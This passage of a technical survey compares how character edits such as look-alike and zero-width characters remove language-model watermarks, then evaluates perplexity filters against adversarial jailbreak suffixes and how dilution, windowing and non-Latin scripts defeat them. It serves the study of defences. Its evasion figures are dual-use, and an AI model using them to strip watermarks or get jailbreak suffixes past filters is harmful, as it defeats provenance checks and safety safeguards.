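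A character edit normally changes the tokens of only one word, but if that word consists of several tokens, the edit may change all of them. When "Lighthouse" goes from two tokens to nine, the text loses three scored positions, because the edit affects the scoring of both original tokens and the one after them. Editing ten such words in a 100-token text would lower z from 5 to about 2.7, while replacing the same twenty tokens with twenty others would lower it to 3.5. Deleting a space can lower the score more than an edit inside a word, because it joins two words and may change the tokens of both.

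### Longer texts

At a fixed edit rate, z still grows with the square root of the text's length. In a 400-token text with the same share of green tokens, z falls from 10 to 7.3, still far above the threshold, when look-alike characters split 10% of the tokens into three each.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* gives a formula for the length that a detector needs. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), a text reaches the score z at

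T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

The detector needs 64 tokens of unedited text to reach the threshold of 4. The ten token replacements in the example leave 70% of the tokens green and raise the required length to 100 tokens. The ten look-alikes leave two-thirds green and raise it to 144 tokens, which correspond to 120 tokens before the splits. At this edit rate, look-alikes nearly double the amount of original text the detector needs.

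An editor therefore has to alter a larger share of a long text. Bringing the expected z down to 4 takes about seven look-alikes or ten whole-token replacements in a 100-token text. In a 400-token text, it takes about 102 look-alikes (25% of the tokens) or 120 replacements (30%). Look-alikes require fewer edits in both cases, but removing a strong watermark from a long document is still not easy.

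The signal in these examples is strong, because three quarters of the tokens are green. It was weaker in Delbianco and colleagues' simulation, where a watermarked token scored 1 about 59.5% of the time, against 50% for ordinary text, and each score depended on four preceding tokens. The detector tolerated replacement of 8% of the tokens when scoring 1,000, 14% when scoring 2,000 and 20% when scoring 4,000.

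### The trade-off in context width

The number of original positions that an edit ruins is h+1, so the choice of h has a large effect on robustness. For the same text and ten edits:

| Context width h | Original positions lost | z after replacing tokens | z after splitting tokens in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Unigram) | 10 | 4.50 | 4.11 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.50 | 2.28 |

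Only Unigram stays above the threshold of 4 after the look-alike edits. Zhao and colleagues proved that one token edit changes at most one scored item under Unigram, two when h = 1, and h+1 in general, so they describe Unigram as twice as robust as the original scheme. They count edits in tokens, so if a look-alike turns one token into three, that is three edits (one replacement and two insertions). The guarantee is therefore much weaker against character edits than the number of visible changes suggests.

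The pattern extends beyond green lists. *TANGO* (2026) presents a watermark for diffusion language models, which need not generate text from left to right. Its detector checks small groups of tokens. After random replacements, each additional token in a group multiplies the expected score by another factor of 1 − d.

A wider context makes it harder for an outsider to work out the green lists by recording which tokens follow which contexts in watermarked text. Unigram has only one list to learn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that learning every list by brute force takes about V^(h+1) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the context width. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for h = 1 and 125 trillion for h = 2. They also noted a drawback of wider contexts, which they called attack amplification. With h = 5, changing one token randomizes the green lists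 of the next five, and about 2.5 of those tokens turn red if the text was entirely green. They recommended a width of 2 or 3 for the simple version of the scheme.

In the example with h = 1, ten token replacements leave z at 4.0 if the editor lacks the key, but can lower it to 2.0 if the editor knows the lists. Widening the context to h = 4 makes the lists much harder to learn, but ten replacements then lower z to 2.5 even without that knowledge. A narrow context is therefore the better choice for a provider that mainly expects casual or blind editing. Zhao and colleagues also favour robustness, and suggest replacing the fixed list from time to time to limit what an outsider can learn.

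### Wider contexts with less amplification

The figures for h = 4 apply to schemes that combine all the context tokens into one seed, so changing any of them changes the green list. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* compares this with two alternatives. "Skip" uses only the token h places back. "Min" hashes each context token separately and uses the smallest result, so replacing one token often leaves the seed unchanged. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the watermarked texts, a small context was the most robust, but at larger widths both alternatives were much more robust than the combined seed. However, Min produced less varied text.

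Both alternatives protect better against replaced tokens than against split ones. With Skip, replacing a token changes the seed at only one later position. Splitting it into three moves every earlier token two places further from the text that follows, so the detector looks up the wrong token at all of the next h positions. With Min and h = 4, assuming random hashes and no repeated tokens, a replacement changes on average 1.6 of the next four seeds, while a split into three changes about 2.8. In the running example, Min would raise z from 2.5 to 3.7 after ten replacements, but only from 2.3 to 2.8 after ten splits. With either scheme, a character edit both dilutes the original signal and destroys more of it than a token replacement does.

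*SOLO* (2026) also uses the smallest hash in a window to determine part of each context. It shows that one replacement changes at most two of these values on average, however wide the window is. By the same reasoning, the limit is six when a token splits into three, because up to three tokens leave a window and three enter it. This bound is of little use for a window of four tokens but a real improvement for a window of fifty.

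But a wide context does not guarantee secrecy. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack on a Min-type scheme with a context of three tokens. The attacker collects statistics on complete contexts and also on one or two of their tokens, which recur far more often. Tokens with small hash values are the most informative because they often determine the green list by themselves. Because Min lets a single token determine the list, an edit does less damage, but the list is also easier to learn.

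## Experiments on removing watermarks with character edits

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack-range argument on five watermarks. Two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B, wrote 100-token continuations of news articles, and the researchers altered these texts in three ways. Character edits changed one character in each randomly chosen token, through a typo, a deletion, a swap of neighbouring letters, an inserted space or zero-width character, or a look-alike character. Token edits replaced randomly chosen words with synonyms. The third method used two paraphrasing models to rewrite the whole text.

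The five watermarks are KGW, Unigram, SynthID-Text, DIP and Unbias. KGW, the original green-list scheme (named after its first three authors), ran with h = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. DIP and Unbias change the model's probabilities after the logits step. The key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens gain probability at each position. Averaged over many keys, the gains and losses should cancel out, so the watermark should not change what the model tends to write.

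An edit rate of 0.1 means ten altered tokens in a 100-token text. The average token in these texts has about five characters, so ten single-character edits change only about 2% of the characters.

### Removal rates by scheme

In the first set of tests, the editor had no access to the detector and knew neither the scheme nor the key. The table shows the removal rates in percent, with OPT first and LLaMA second:

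| Watermark | Character edits, rate 0.1 | Synonyms, rate 0.1 | Character edits, rate 0.5 | Synonyms, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 22.3 / 22.6 | 2.2 / 13.6 | 99.5 / 98.3 | 97.3 / 96.8 |
| SynthID-Text | 13.7 / 18.2 | 7.1 / 10.6 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 95.7 / 96.9 |
| Unigram | 7.9 / 15.6 | 5.2 / 5.6 | 90.7 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 53.7 |
| DIP | 65.9 / 81.5 | 59.2 / 71.9 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| Unbias | 67.3 / 77.5 | 56.8 / 74.6 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.4 |

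At an edit rate of 0.1, character edits removed the first three watermarks from 16.7% of texts on average, compared with 7.4% for synonyms. For KGW, the advantage ranges from less than twofold on LLaMA to tenfold on OPT. DIP and Unbias usually fail after either kind of edit, so character edits have little advantage against them. Look-alikes removed more watermarks than the other four kinds of character edit, especially at low edit rates, which is expected if look-alikes split tokens into more pieces.

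Character edits at a rate of 0.5 remove almost every watermark, but they leave an error or a foreign character in every second token. One paraphraser, set to alter about half of the tokens, removed fewer watermarks than character edits did in every case except Unigram on LLaMA. However, its output is ordinary prose, so it damages the text less at a similar edit rate.

### Why AUC stays high when removal succeeds

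Before any edits, the detectors had an average AUC of 1.000. Afterwards, the averages over all five schemes and both models were:

| Edit rate | Character edits | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| 0.3 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.729 |

Character edits removed the DIP watermark from two thirds of the OPT texts, even though the AUC was still 0.971. This is possible because AUC measures only how texts rank. Most edited texts still scored higher than ordinary text, but no longer high enough to count as watermarked. An AUC of 0.983 at the same edit rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the attack failed.

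By a rough calculation, that threshold would wrongly flag only about one ordinary text in 1,000. If the scores of ordinary and edited texts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.971 means that the average edited text scores 2.7 standard deviations above the average ordinary text. For 66% of edited texts to miss the threshold, it must lie about 3.1 standard deviations above the ordinary average. With a looser threshold that allows 1% false positives, the removal rate would fall to about 36%. At 5% false positives, a rate few schools would accept, it would be about 15%.

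Zhang and colleagues used the thresholds that each scheme's designers recommend. These thresholds may produce different numbers of false alarms, so the removal rates for different schemes are hard to compare.

At high edit rates, the removal rate doesn't show how much the schemes differ. Character edits that altered half of the tokens removed more than 80% of the watermarks for every scheme. But Unigram still had an AUC of 0.961 on OPT and 0.937 on LLaMA, so most of its signal remained for a detector with a lower threshold. KGW had AUCs of 0.704 and 0.845, while SynthID-Text was close to guessing at 0.553 and 0.608.

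### Why some schemes resist better

Context width explains most of this pattern. By the survival formula in the previous section, a position at an edit rate of 0.5 keeps its signal with a probability of 50% under Unigram, 25% under KGW with h = 1, and 3% under a scheme with h = 4, like the simplified SynthID-Text that Delbianco and colleagues simulated. The AUCs at that edit rate fall in the same order.

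SynthID-Text did much better than DIP at an edit rate of 0.1, and context width does not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each scheme's scores fell, as a share of the range between the lowest score of any ordinary text and the highest of any watermarked one. On OPT, character edits lowered SynthID-Text scores by 22% of that range and DIP scores by 20%, yet only 14% of the SynthID-Text texts fell below the threshold, against 66% of the DIP texts. The DIP texts must have started closer to the threshold. SynthID-Text's larger margin was gone by an edit rate of 0.5. Unigram resists because the edits lower its scores less, by only 8% of the range.

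Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness of Unbias in *Watermark under Fire*. It changes the probabilities very sharply, for example by ruling out half of the vocabulary at each position. If the detector checks a token against the wrong key, the token carries no signal with a green list, but with Unbias it may look like one that the watermarked model would never have chosen, which can count as evidence against the watermark.

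### Access to the detector

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. In the first, the provider keeps the detector private, and the editor sees only the model's output. All the results above come from this level. In the second, the detector is public, but each user can query it only a limited number of times. In both cases, the editor knows nothing about the watermarking scheme and cannot see inside the model.

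Feedback from the detector helped the researchers decide which tokens to alter. It raised the average removal rate of character edits at an edit rate of 0.1 to about 65%, from 35% on OPT and 43% on LLaMA. With the same feedback, synonyms reached only 39%. The results with character edits by scheme were:

| Watermark | OPT, no detector | OPT, with feedback | LLaMA, no detector | LLaMA, with feedback |
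|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 22% | 50% | 23% | 42% |
| SynthID-Text | 14% | 42% | 18% | 36% |
| Unigram | 8% | 66% | 16% | 74% |
| DIP | 66% | 85% | 82% | 90% |
| Unbias | 67% | 84% | 78% | 87% |

Unigram goes from the most robust scheme to one of the weaker ones, probably because it uses a single green list. A word that raises the score in one text raises it in every other text, so what an editor learns from one text applies to the rest. Even without a detector, the researchers could exploit this to some extent by targeting words that are unusually common in watermarked text. On OPT, this raised the removal rate of character edits against Unigram from 8% to 27%. On LLaMA, it barely changed the rate for character edits but raised the rate for synonyms from 6% to 37%. The gains against the other schemes were much smaller.

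The "limited" access was fairly generous, at up to 50,000 queries per scheme, although the researchers could reuse what they learned on any number of texts. They also assumed that the detector returns a score. A provider could reveal less per query by returning only a yes or no, and could block an account if it noticed thousands of queries coming from it. With unrestricted access, the removal rate rose to between 80% and 100%, depending on the scheme.

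### What readers notice

Zhang and colleagues call their character edits visually imperceptible. To check this, they asked 15 people to rate 200 texts each, without telling them which were edited. The raters scored grammar and coherence, correctness, fluency and overall quality from 0 to 3. Unedited watermarked texts averaged 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, character edits 2.24 and synonym replacements 1.26.

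The edited texts scored 0.39 points lower than the unedited ones, far outside the margins of error of 0.06 and 0.03, which suggests that readers perceived at least some of the edits. The ratings do not separate the kinds of character edit, though some are surely easier to see than others. Zero-width characters and good homoglyphs may go unseen, but a reader will see a typo, and ten in one short paragraph look careless at best. Some of the homoglyphs in the paper's examples are letters with a small accent mark, which an attentive reader can spot. The raters were judging quality rather than looking for changes, so their scores do not measure how often a suspicious teacher or editor would notice the edits.

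The comparison with synonyms is biased in favor of the character edits. A program picked the synonyms for randomly chosen words, and the very low rating suggests that many did not fit the sentence. A person replacing words by hand would do much better.

The automatic quality scores are less convincing than the human ones. Zhang and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which rose much less after character edits than after synonym replacement. On LLaMA, however, character edits raised perplexity by an average of 54% at an edit rate of 0.1 but by only 47% at 0.5. A text with five times as many errors can't be more fluent. The edits probably created many extra fragments that were easy to predict, which lowered the average.

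Zhang and colleagues count every text that escapes detection as a success, however badly it reads. Other studies suggest that this makes a large difference, although they tested different attacks:

- In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a study of attacks that rewrite a text in many small steps, the average removal rate was 26.1%. It fell to 10.5% once people had checked whether the texts were still as good as before.
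- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested an attack that replaces individual tokens. It removed 186 of 191 detected SynthID-Text watermarks, but only 49 of those texts also passed an automatic quality check. When a language model simply rewrote the texts, it removed 178 of 192 watermarks and 170 of the results passed.

Anyone who can get a decent model to rewrite a text has little reason to fill it with typos. Look-alike and zero-width characters are more attractive to someone who wants to keep the exact wording.

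### Length, models and watermark strength

Zhang and colleagues varied text length from 50 to 200 tokens at an edit rate of 0.2 and found that KGW and Unigram were harder to remove from longer texts. Their test on French texts generated by LLaMA shows the same effect. At an edit rate of 0.1, character edits removed KGW from 12.1% of 100-token texts, which are about a paragraph long, but from only 0.8% of 200-token texts. At an edit rate of 0.5, they removed it from 98% of the shorter texts and 91% of the longer ones.

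The researchers explain this by wrongly saying that longer texts need a larger share of green tokens to count as watermarked. At a threshold of z > 4, a 200-token text needs just over 64% green tokens, compared with 70% for a 100-token text.

SynthID-Text benefited less from longer texts. In English its removal rate stayed roughly level or rose slightly, and in French it fell from 15.4% to 9.7% at an edit rate of 0.1. This makes sense if the detector compares the average token score with a fixed threshold. A longer text makes the average steadier without moving the threshold, so extra length helps detection if the edited text's true average is still above the threshold, but makes removal more certain if it has dropped below.

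A more serious limitation is that both models are small by current standards, and OPT-1.3B dates from 2022. Liang and colleagues found that most watermarks were somewhat harder to detect in text from a Llama 3 model than in text from OPT-1.3B. They attribute this to Llama 3's more confident predictions, which reduce a watermark's influence on the choice of token.

In MarkSec, some watermarks were hard to detect even without an attack. Li and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. Across models and runs on web text, the detectors caught 92–100% of unedited KGW texts and 93–99% of SynthID-Text texts, but only 72–91% for Unigram and 57–86% for DIP. Detection also varied with the type of text. The detector caught 192 of 200 SynthID-Text outputs on web text, but only 113 of 200 on a collection of everyday instructions.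 If an unedited text is near the detection threshold, even a few character edits could remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues' figures, which start from almost perfect detection, may therefore be too low for some practical uses.

Instruction tuning is probably not the main cause, at least for KGW. When Li and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, detection before the attack differed by at most 4.5 percentage points.

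Zhang and colleagues also used the usual watermark strength, δ = 2. A provider could raise it, though this would make the text somewhat worse. In the worked example from the previous section, ten look-alikes lowered z from 5 to 3.65 when 75% of the original tokens were green. If a stronger bias had made 85% of them green, z would have fallen from 7 to 5.1, still well above the threshold.

### Other benchmarks

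Liang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger and newer model, which wrote summaries of research papers. Their character edits were typos, which swap letters for others, and misspellings from a list of common ones. They did not test look-alikes or zero-width characters. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they fixed the false-positive rate at 1% for every scheme, so the results are easier to compare. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that the detectors still caught:

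| Watermark | No edits | Typos | Misspellings | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.3% | 22.2% | 91.5% | 88.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 32.1% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 93.0% | 73.8% | 97.6% |
| DIP | 97.8% | 92.0% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Unbias | 98.0% | 3.3% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Gumbel | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

These typo results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues on four of the five shared schemes. Unigram is robust, Unbias fails, and KGW and SynthID-Text are in between. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) also found Unbias fragile under random token edits to 50-token texts. The misspellings weakened KGW and Unbias far less than the typos did, perhaps because the list covers only some words.

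The two studies report conflicting results for DIP. Liang and colleagues still detected 92% of its texts after typos, while Zhang and colleagues removed the watermark from 66% to 82% of texts by altering only a tenth of the tokens. Different thresholds cannot explain this, because a detector that catches 92% of texts at 1% false positives must have an AUC of at least 0.91, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the AUC for DIP was already down to about 0.7 at an edit rate of 0.3. If Liang and colleagues had used a much lower edit rate, detection of KGW should not have fallen to 22%. A difference in the detectors is more plausible. Zhang and colleagues describe a DIP detector that compares the probabilities of the watermarked and original models, whereas Liang and colleagues say that theirs does not need the model.

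There are reasons to trust Zhang and colleagues more on this point. In Liang and colleagues' data, expanding contractions ("I'm" to "I am") reduced detection of DIP to 83%, further than typos did, although it should alter far fewer tokens. The same happened with Unigram, so some of these figures may come from small samples. MarkSec also suggests that DIP is fragile. Its five main removal attacks include no character edits, but each removed at least 85% of the detected DIP watermarks on web text, on every model tested, compared with a minimum of 46% for KGW.

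The Gumbel scheme in the table survives typos even though its key depends on the preceding tokens. Once the key is fixed, the choice of each token is deterministic, so every surviving position carries a lot of evidence. Liang and colleagues detected it reliably in unedited texts of only 20 tokens, while they detected about half of the Unigram texts at that length. A scheme can therefore resist edits either by limiting how much of the watermark they destroy or by carrying enough evidence to remain detectable after losing some. However, Gumbel did worse than the green-list schemes on their measures of text quality.

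Better scoring can recover some of the lost detection without changing the watermark. Liang and colleagues tested a KGW detector that gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. This raised detection after typos from 22% to 47%.

MarkMyWords, an earlier benchmark by Piet and colleagues, also includes typos and misspellings. Its typo test gives each character a 5% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. At about five characters per token, this damages roughly 23% of the tokens, more than twice the lower edit rate in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) applies these tests to two newer watermarks. HeavyWater remained at least as detectable as a green-list scheme and a Gumbel scheme, although its designers had not optimized it for robustness.

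According to Liang and colleagues, MarkMyWords describes Unigram as not robust because it ignores context. Liang and colleagues' own results and those of Zhang and colleagues contradict this for edits made without access to a detector. When the attacker had feedback from a detector, though, Unigram's fixed list became a weakness, and character edits to a tenth of the tokens removed the watermark from about 70% of texts.

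## Tests of perplexity filters against adversarial suffixes

Perplexity filters face a different kind of altered text from watermark detectors. Researchers proposed them in 2023 to stop adversarial suffixes.

### Why the first suffixes had high perplexity

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for such suffixes. It tries different tokens and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. As *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out, this objective does not reward fluency. The result is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code, and a model trained on human writing gives those tokens very low probabilities.

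### The first filters

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All the prompts were above 200, except some in which the search had left its harmless starting string in place.

Perplexity filters can also block ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 such prompts from seven collections, and some had a perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, formulas, code or spelling mistakes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which one typo raises GPT-2's perplexity from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd", enough for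 a filter with a threshold of 1,000 to block the sentence.

Alon and Kamfonas solved this by adding a second feature, the number of tokens. A suffix comes after a complete request, so the attacks are fairly long, while the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity are very short. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on both features and compared it with a plain perplexity threshold. They measured performance with F2, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first. On the test set, the best threshold, about 1,000, reached 87.2% and the classifier reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 working suffix prompts and, judging by the F2 scores, raised only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts.

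All these suffixes came from one program with one default starting length, so the classifier may have learned a length range that fits only this attack. It also missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, whose perplexity was as low as that of ordinary text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters on five chat models with about seven billion parameters each. Both filters use the perplexity computed by the model under attack. One averages over the whole prompt. The other splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and flags it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. The researchers set each threshold at the highest score in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every AdvBench request passes when it has no suffix.

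The filters caught every prompt with a GCG suffix, except for 1% that passed the whole-prompt filter on one model. But they also flagged harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with the windowed filter's rate ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten harmless queries. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found a similar problem with its perplexity filter, which handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 98% for Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content.

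Setting the threshold on AdvBench requests probably explains part of this. Those requests are short English sentences in a uniform style, while everyday instructions vary much more. Later studies set the threshold on harmless prompts instead, which controls the false-positive rate for similar prompts but not for others.

### Dilution and windows

Whole-prompt filters have a weakness that follows from averaging. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens with a surprise of 8 nats each. (A nat is the unit of surprise when one uses natural logarithms, so 8 nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 2,981.) The ordinary text around it has a surprise of 3 nats per token, for a perplexity of 20. With 20 ordinary tokens, the average is (160 + 60) / 40 = 5.5 nats, and the perplexity is e^5.5, or 245. More ordinary text dilutes the suffix further:

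| Ordinary tokens beside the suffix | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2,981 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 245 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 55 |
| 180 | 3.5 | 33 |
| 480 | 3.2 | 25 |

A window that contains only suffix tokens has a perplexity of 2,981 in every row. The suffix here is milder than most of those that Alon and Kamfonas generated. It would need an average surprise of 10.8 nats per token for the 40-token prompt to reach a perplexity of 1,000. That is about the surprise each token would have if GPT-2 assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

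*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that attackers can exploit dilution. The models were forbidden only to write the word "purple", which avoided arguments about what counts as harmful. Three models trained to avoid the word, combined with a filter based on perplexity and length, stopped 100% of plain GCG suffixes. When the attack diluted the suffix to get past the filter, the defense held in only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of cases on the three models. Almost all the diluted prompts had a lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test. Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack. Their conclusion is convincing for perplexity averaged over the whole prompt, but they did not test perplexity within windows, and the suffix itself had not become any more fluent.

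Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, compared the two approaches on 13 models. One of the attacks they tested combines a suffix of about 25 tokens with a fixed text of about 500. Their windowed filter moves a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and takes the highest score. They set each threshold so that it would flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests for which the attack still succeeded on four of the models:

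| Model | No filter | Whole-prompt average | Window, scored by the target model | Window, scored by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.1 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.2 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 84.9 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 82.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 3.1 |

The whole-prompt filter never stopped this attack on any of the 13 models, although it stopped nearly all plain GCG suffixes. The windowed filter worked only with a suitable scoring model. Qwen-7B's own probabilities were useless, while scoring with a safety-tuned version of Llama-3-8B kept the attack's success rate to at most 3.1% on every model. The 0.5% false-positive rate is rough because it represents only three prompts out of 600.

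The window length also matters. With fixed chunks of ten tokens, a 20-token suffix always fills at least one chunk. A ten-token suffix may fall half in one chunk and half in the next, and in the constructed example each chunk would then score 245 instead of 2,981. A sliding window avoids this. Jain and colleagues found that a window of ten tokens worked best on average across the suffix lengths they tried, but that the result depended heavily on both window length and suffix length. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) notes that scoring the suffix alone would work better than scoring the whole prompt. In practice, however, a filter cannot determine where a suffix begins.

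Checking a prompt in windows also gives the filter more chances to flag an ordinary prompt. If each of the 20 ten-token windows in a 200-token prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the prompt would have a 9.5% chance of being flagged. A provider can raise the threshold to correct for this, but then suffixes with lower perplexity pass.

Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters on Gemini 1.5 against instructions hidden in emails, which an assistant might read and obey. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the filter caught between 68% and 90% of unreadable, machine-optimized attacks in three set-ups, with false-positive rates of at most 1%. A 20-token window gave the best trade-off in their data, catching 81% of these attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They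 warn that emails with code, web addresses or mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic.

### Scores per token and per byte

Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Take a constructed example, an eight-letter word that a model reads as one token with a surprise of 6 nats. A small edit that keeps the length the same splits it into four tokens with a combined surprise of 12 nats:

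| Version | Tokens | Total surprise | Perplexity per token | Surprise per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word | 1 | 6 nats | 403 | 0.75 nats |
| Four pieces | 4 | 12 nats | 20 | 1.5 nats |

The edit doubles the word's total surprise but spreads it over four tokens, which cuts the word's perplexity to a twentieth. The effect is smaller in a sentence. If 19 other tokens have a surprise of 3 nats each, the edit lowers the sentence's perplexity from 23 to 20.

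Suppose a text averages L nats of surprise per token and an edit splits one token into m pieces. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, perplexity rises only if the edit adds more than (m − 1)L nats to the text's total surprise. In this example, L = 3.15 and the threshold is 9.45 nats. The edit adds only 6, so perplexity falls.

A filter could instead divide the total surprise by the number of bytes. Splitting a word doesn't change its bytes, so this score rises whenever the total does. In the example, the word's score doubles, as does its surprise per character. A look-alike or invisible character adds one to three bytes, which hardly matters in a long text.

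A per-byte threshold set on English will not suit Chinese, because Chinese characters take more bytes than English letters. Per-byte scoring may also shrink the contrast between a suffix and ordinary text. If suffix tokens average 8 nats of surprisal and eight letters, and ordinary tokens average 3 nats and four letters, the suffix is 2.7 times as surprising per token but only 1.3 times as surprising per byte. Averaging over bytes also dilutes a suffix, just as averaging over tokens does.

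Alon and Kamfonas, Jain and colleagues, and Mura and colleagues all measured perplexity per token, so their experiments don't show whether scoring per token or per byte works better. Zhang and colleagues' watermark experiments give some indirect evidence that segmentation affects perplexity, because extra fragments that are easy to predict would explain their odd perplexity figures. A single typo in a short text usually raises perplexity. If the extra "d" in "goodd" adds one token to the four in the film example, total surprise rises from about 20 to 35 nats, and the score increases both per token and per byte.

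Perplexity scores are not comparable across language models when each model computes its own. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a filter that predicts each token only from the one before it, based on counts from a trillion tokens of mainly English text. The filter scores windows of eight tokens with a threshold of 38,276, which 99.9% of real text passes.

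When they translated 300 harmful requests into twelve languages, the filter's rejection rates differed enormously:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | German | 29.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% | Korean | 0.0% |

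It rejected only 0.3% of the English originals. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences to how complex each language's word forms are, but this doesn't explain why Russian does so much better than Spanish. The script is a better predictor, since every language with a rate above 1% uses the Latin alphabet.

The filter's formula may explain this. It adds one to every count so that no pair of tokens has a probability of zero. After a token that is missing from the counts, all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, which gives a perplexity of 32,000. This is below the threshold, so text in a script that the counts barely cover can pass regardless of its content. Finnish words break into fragments that are common in English but rarely follow one another, and the formula gives such pairs a lower probability than random choice would. The low rates for Korean and Chinese may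 therefore mean that the filter can't assess text in those languages at all.

### Random retokenization as a defense

Jain and colleagues also tested a defense that splits a prompt into different tokens instead of blocking it. They reasoned that a suffix may depend on an exact combination of tokens, which a different split might disrupt. They used BPE-dropout, a technique from machine translation that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges.

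With the toy tokenizer from the first section, "hug" needs two merges, "u" with "g" and then "h" with "ug". If each merge has a 40% chance of being skipped, "hug" has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of staying whole. It splits into "h" and "ug" in 24% of cases and into three single letters in 40%. A suffix of 20 such tokens would have about a 1 in 750 million chance of staying whole.

The measured effect was much weaker than that calculation suggests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded at a dropout rate of 40%:

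| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, random tokens | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon-7B | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

On Vicuna, the suffix added 73 percentage points to the success rate with normal tokens and 41 with random ones. On Guanaco, the gain fell from 64 points to 19. Many suffixes evidently work even when most of their tokens have changed. Falcon is a poor test because the researchers had optimized the suffix on the other two models, and it gave no advantage on Falcon even with normal tokens. They also tried an attack designed to survive the defense, but it did no better than the original attack on Vicuna or Guanaco.

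The defense also raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix, from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspected that safety training works less well when a request is split into unfamiliar tokens.

Random retokenization also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Retokenization makes every prompt longer, too. Having another model paraphrase the prompt protected Vicuna better, reducing the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, about the same as without a suffix. But paraphrasing lowered answer quality by roughly 10% to 15% and needs an extra model call.

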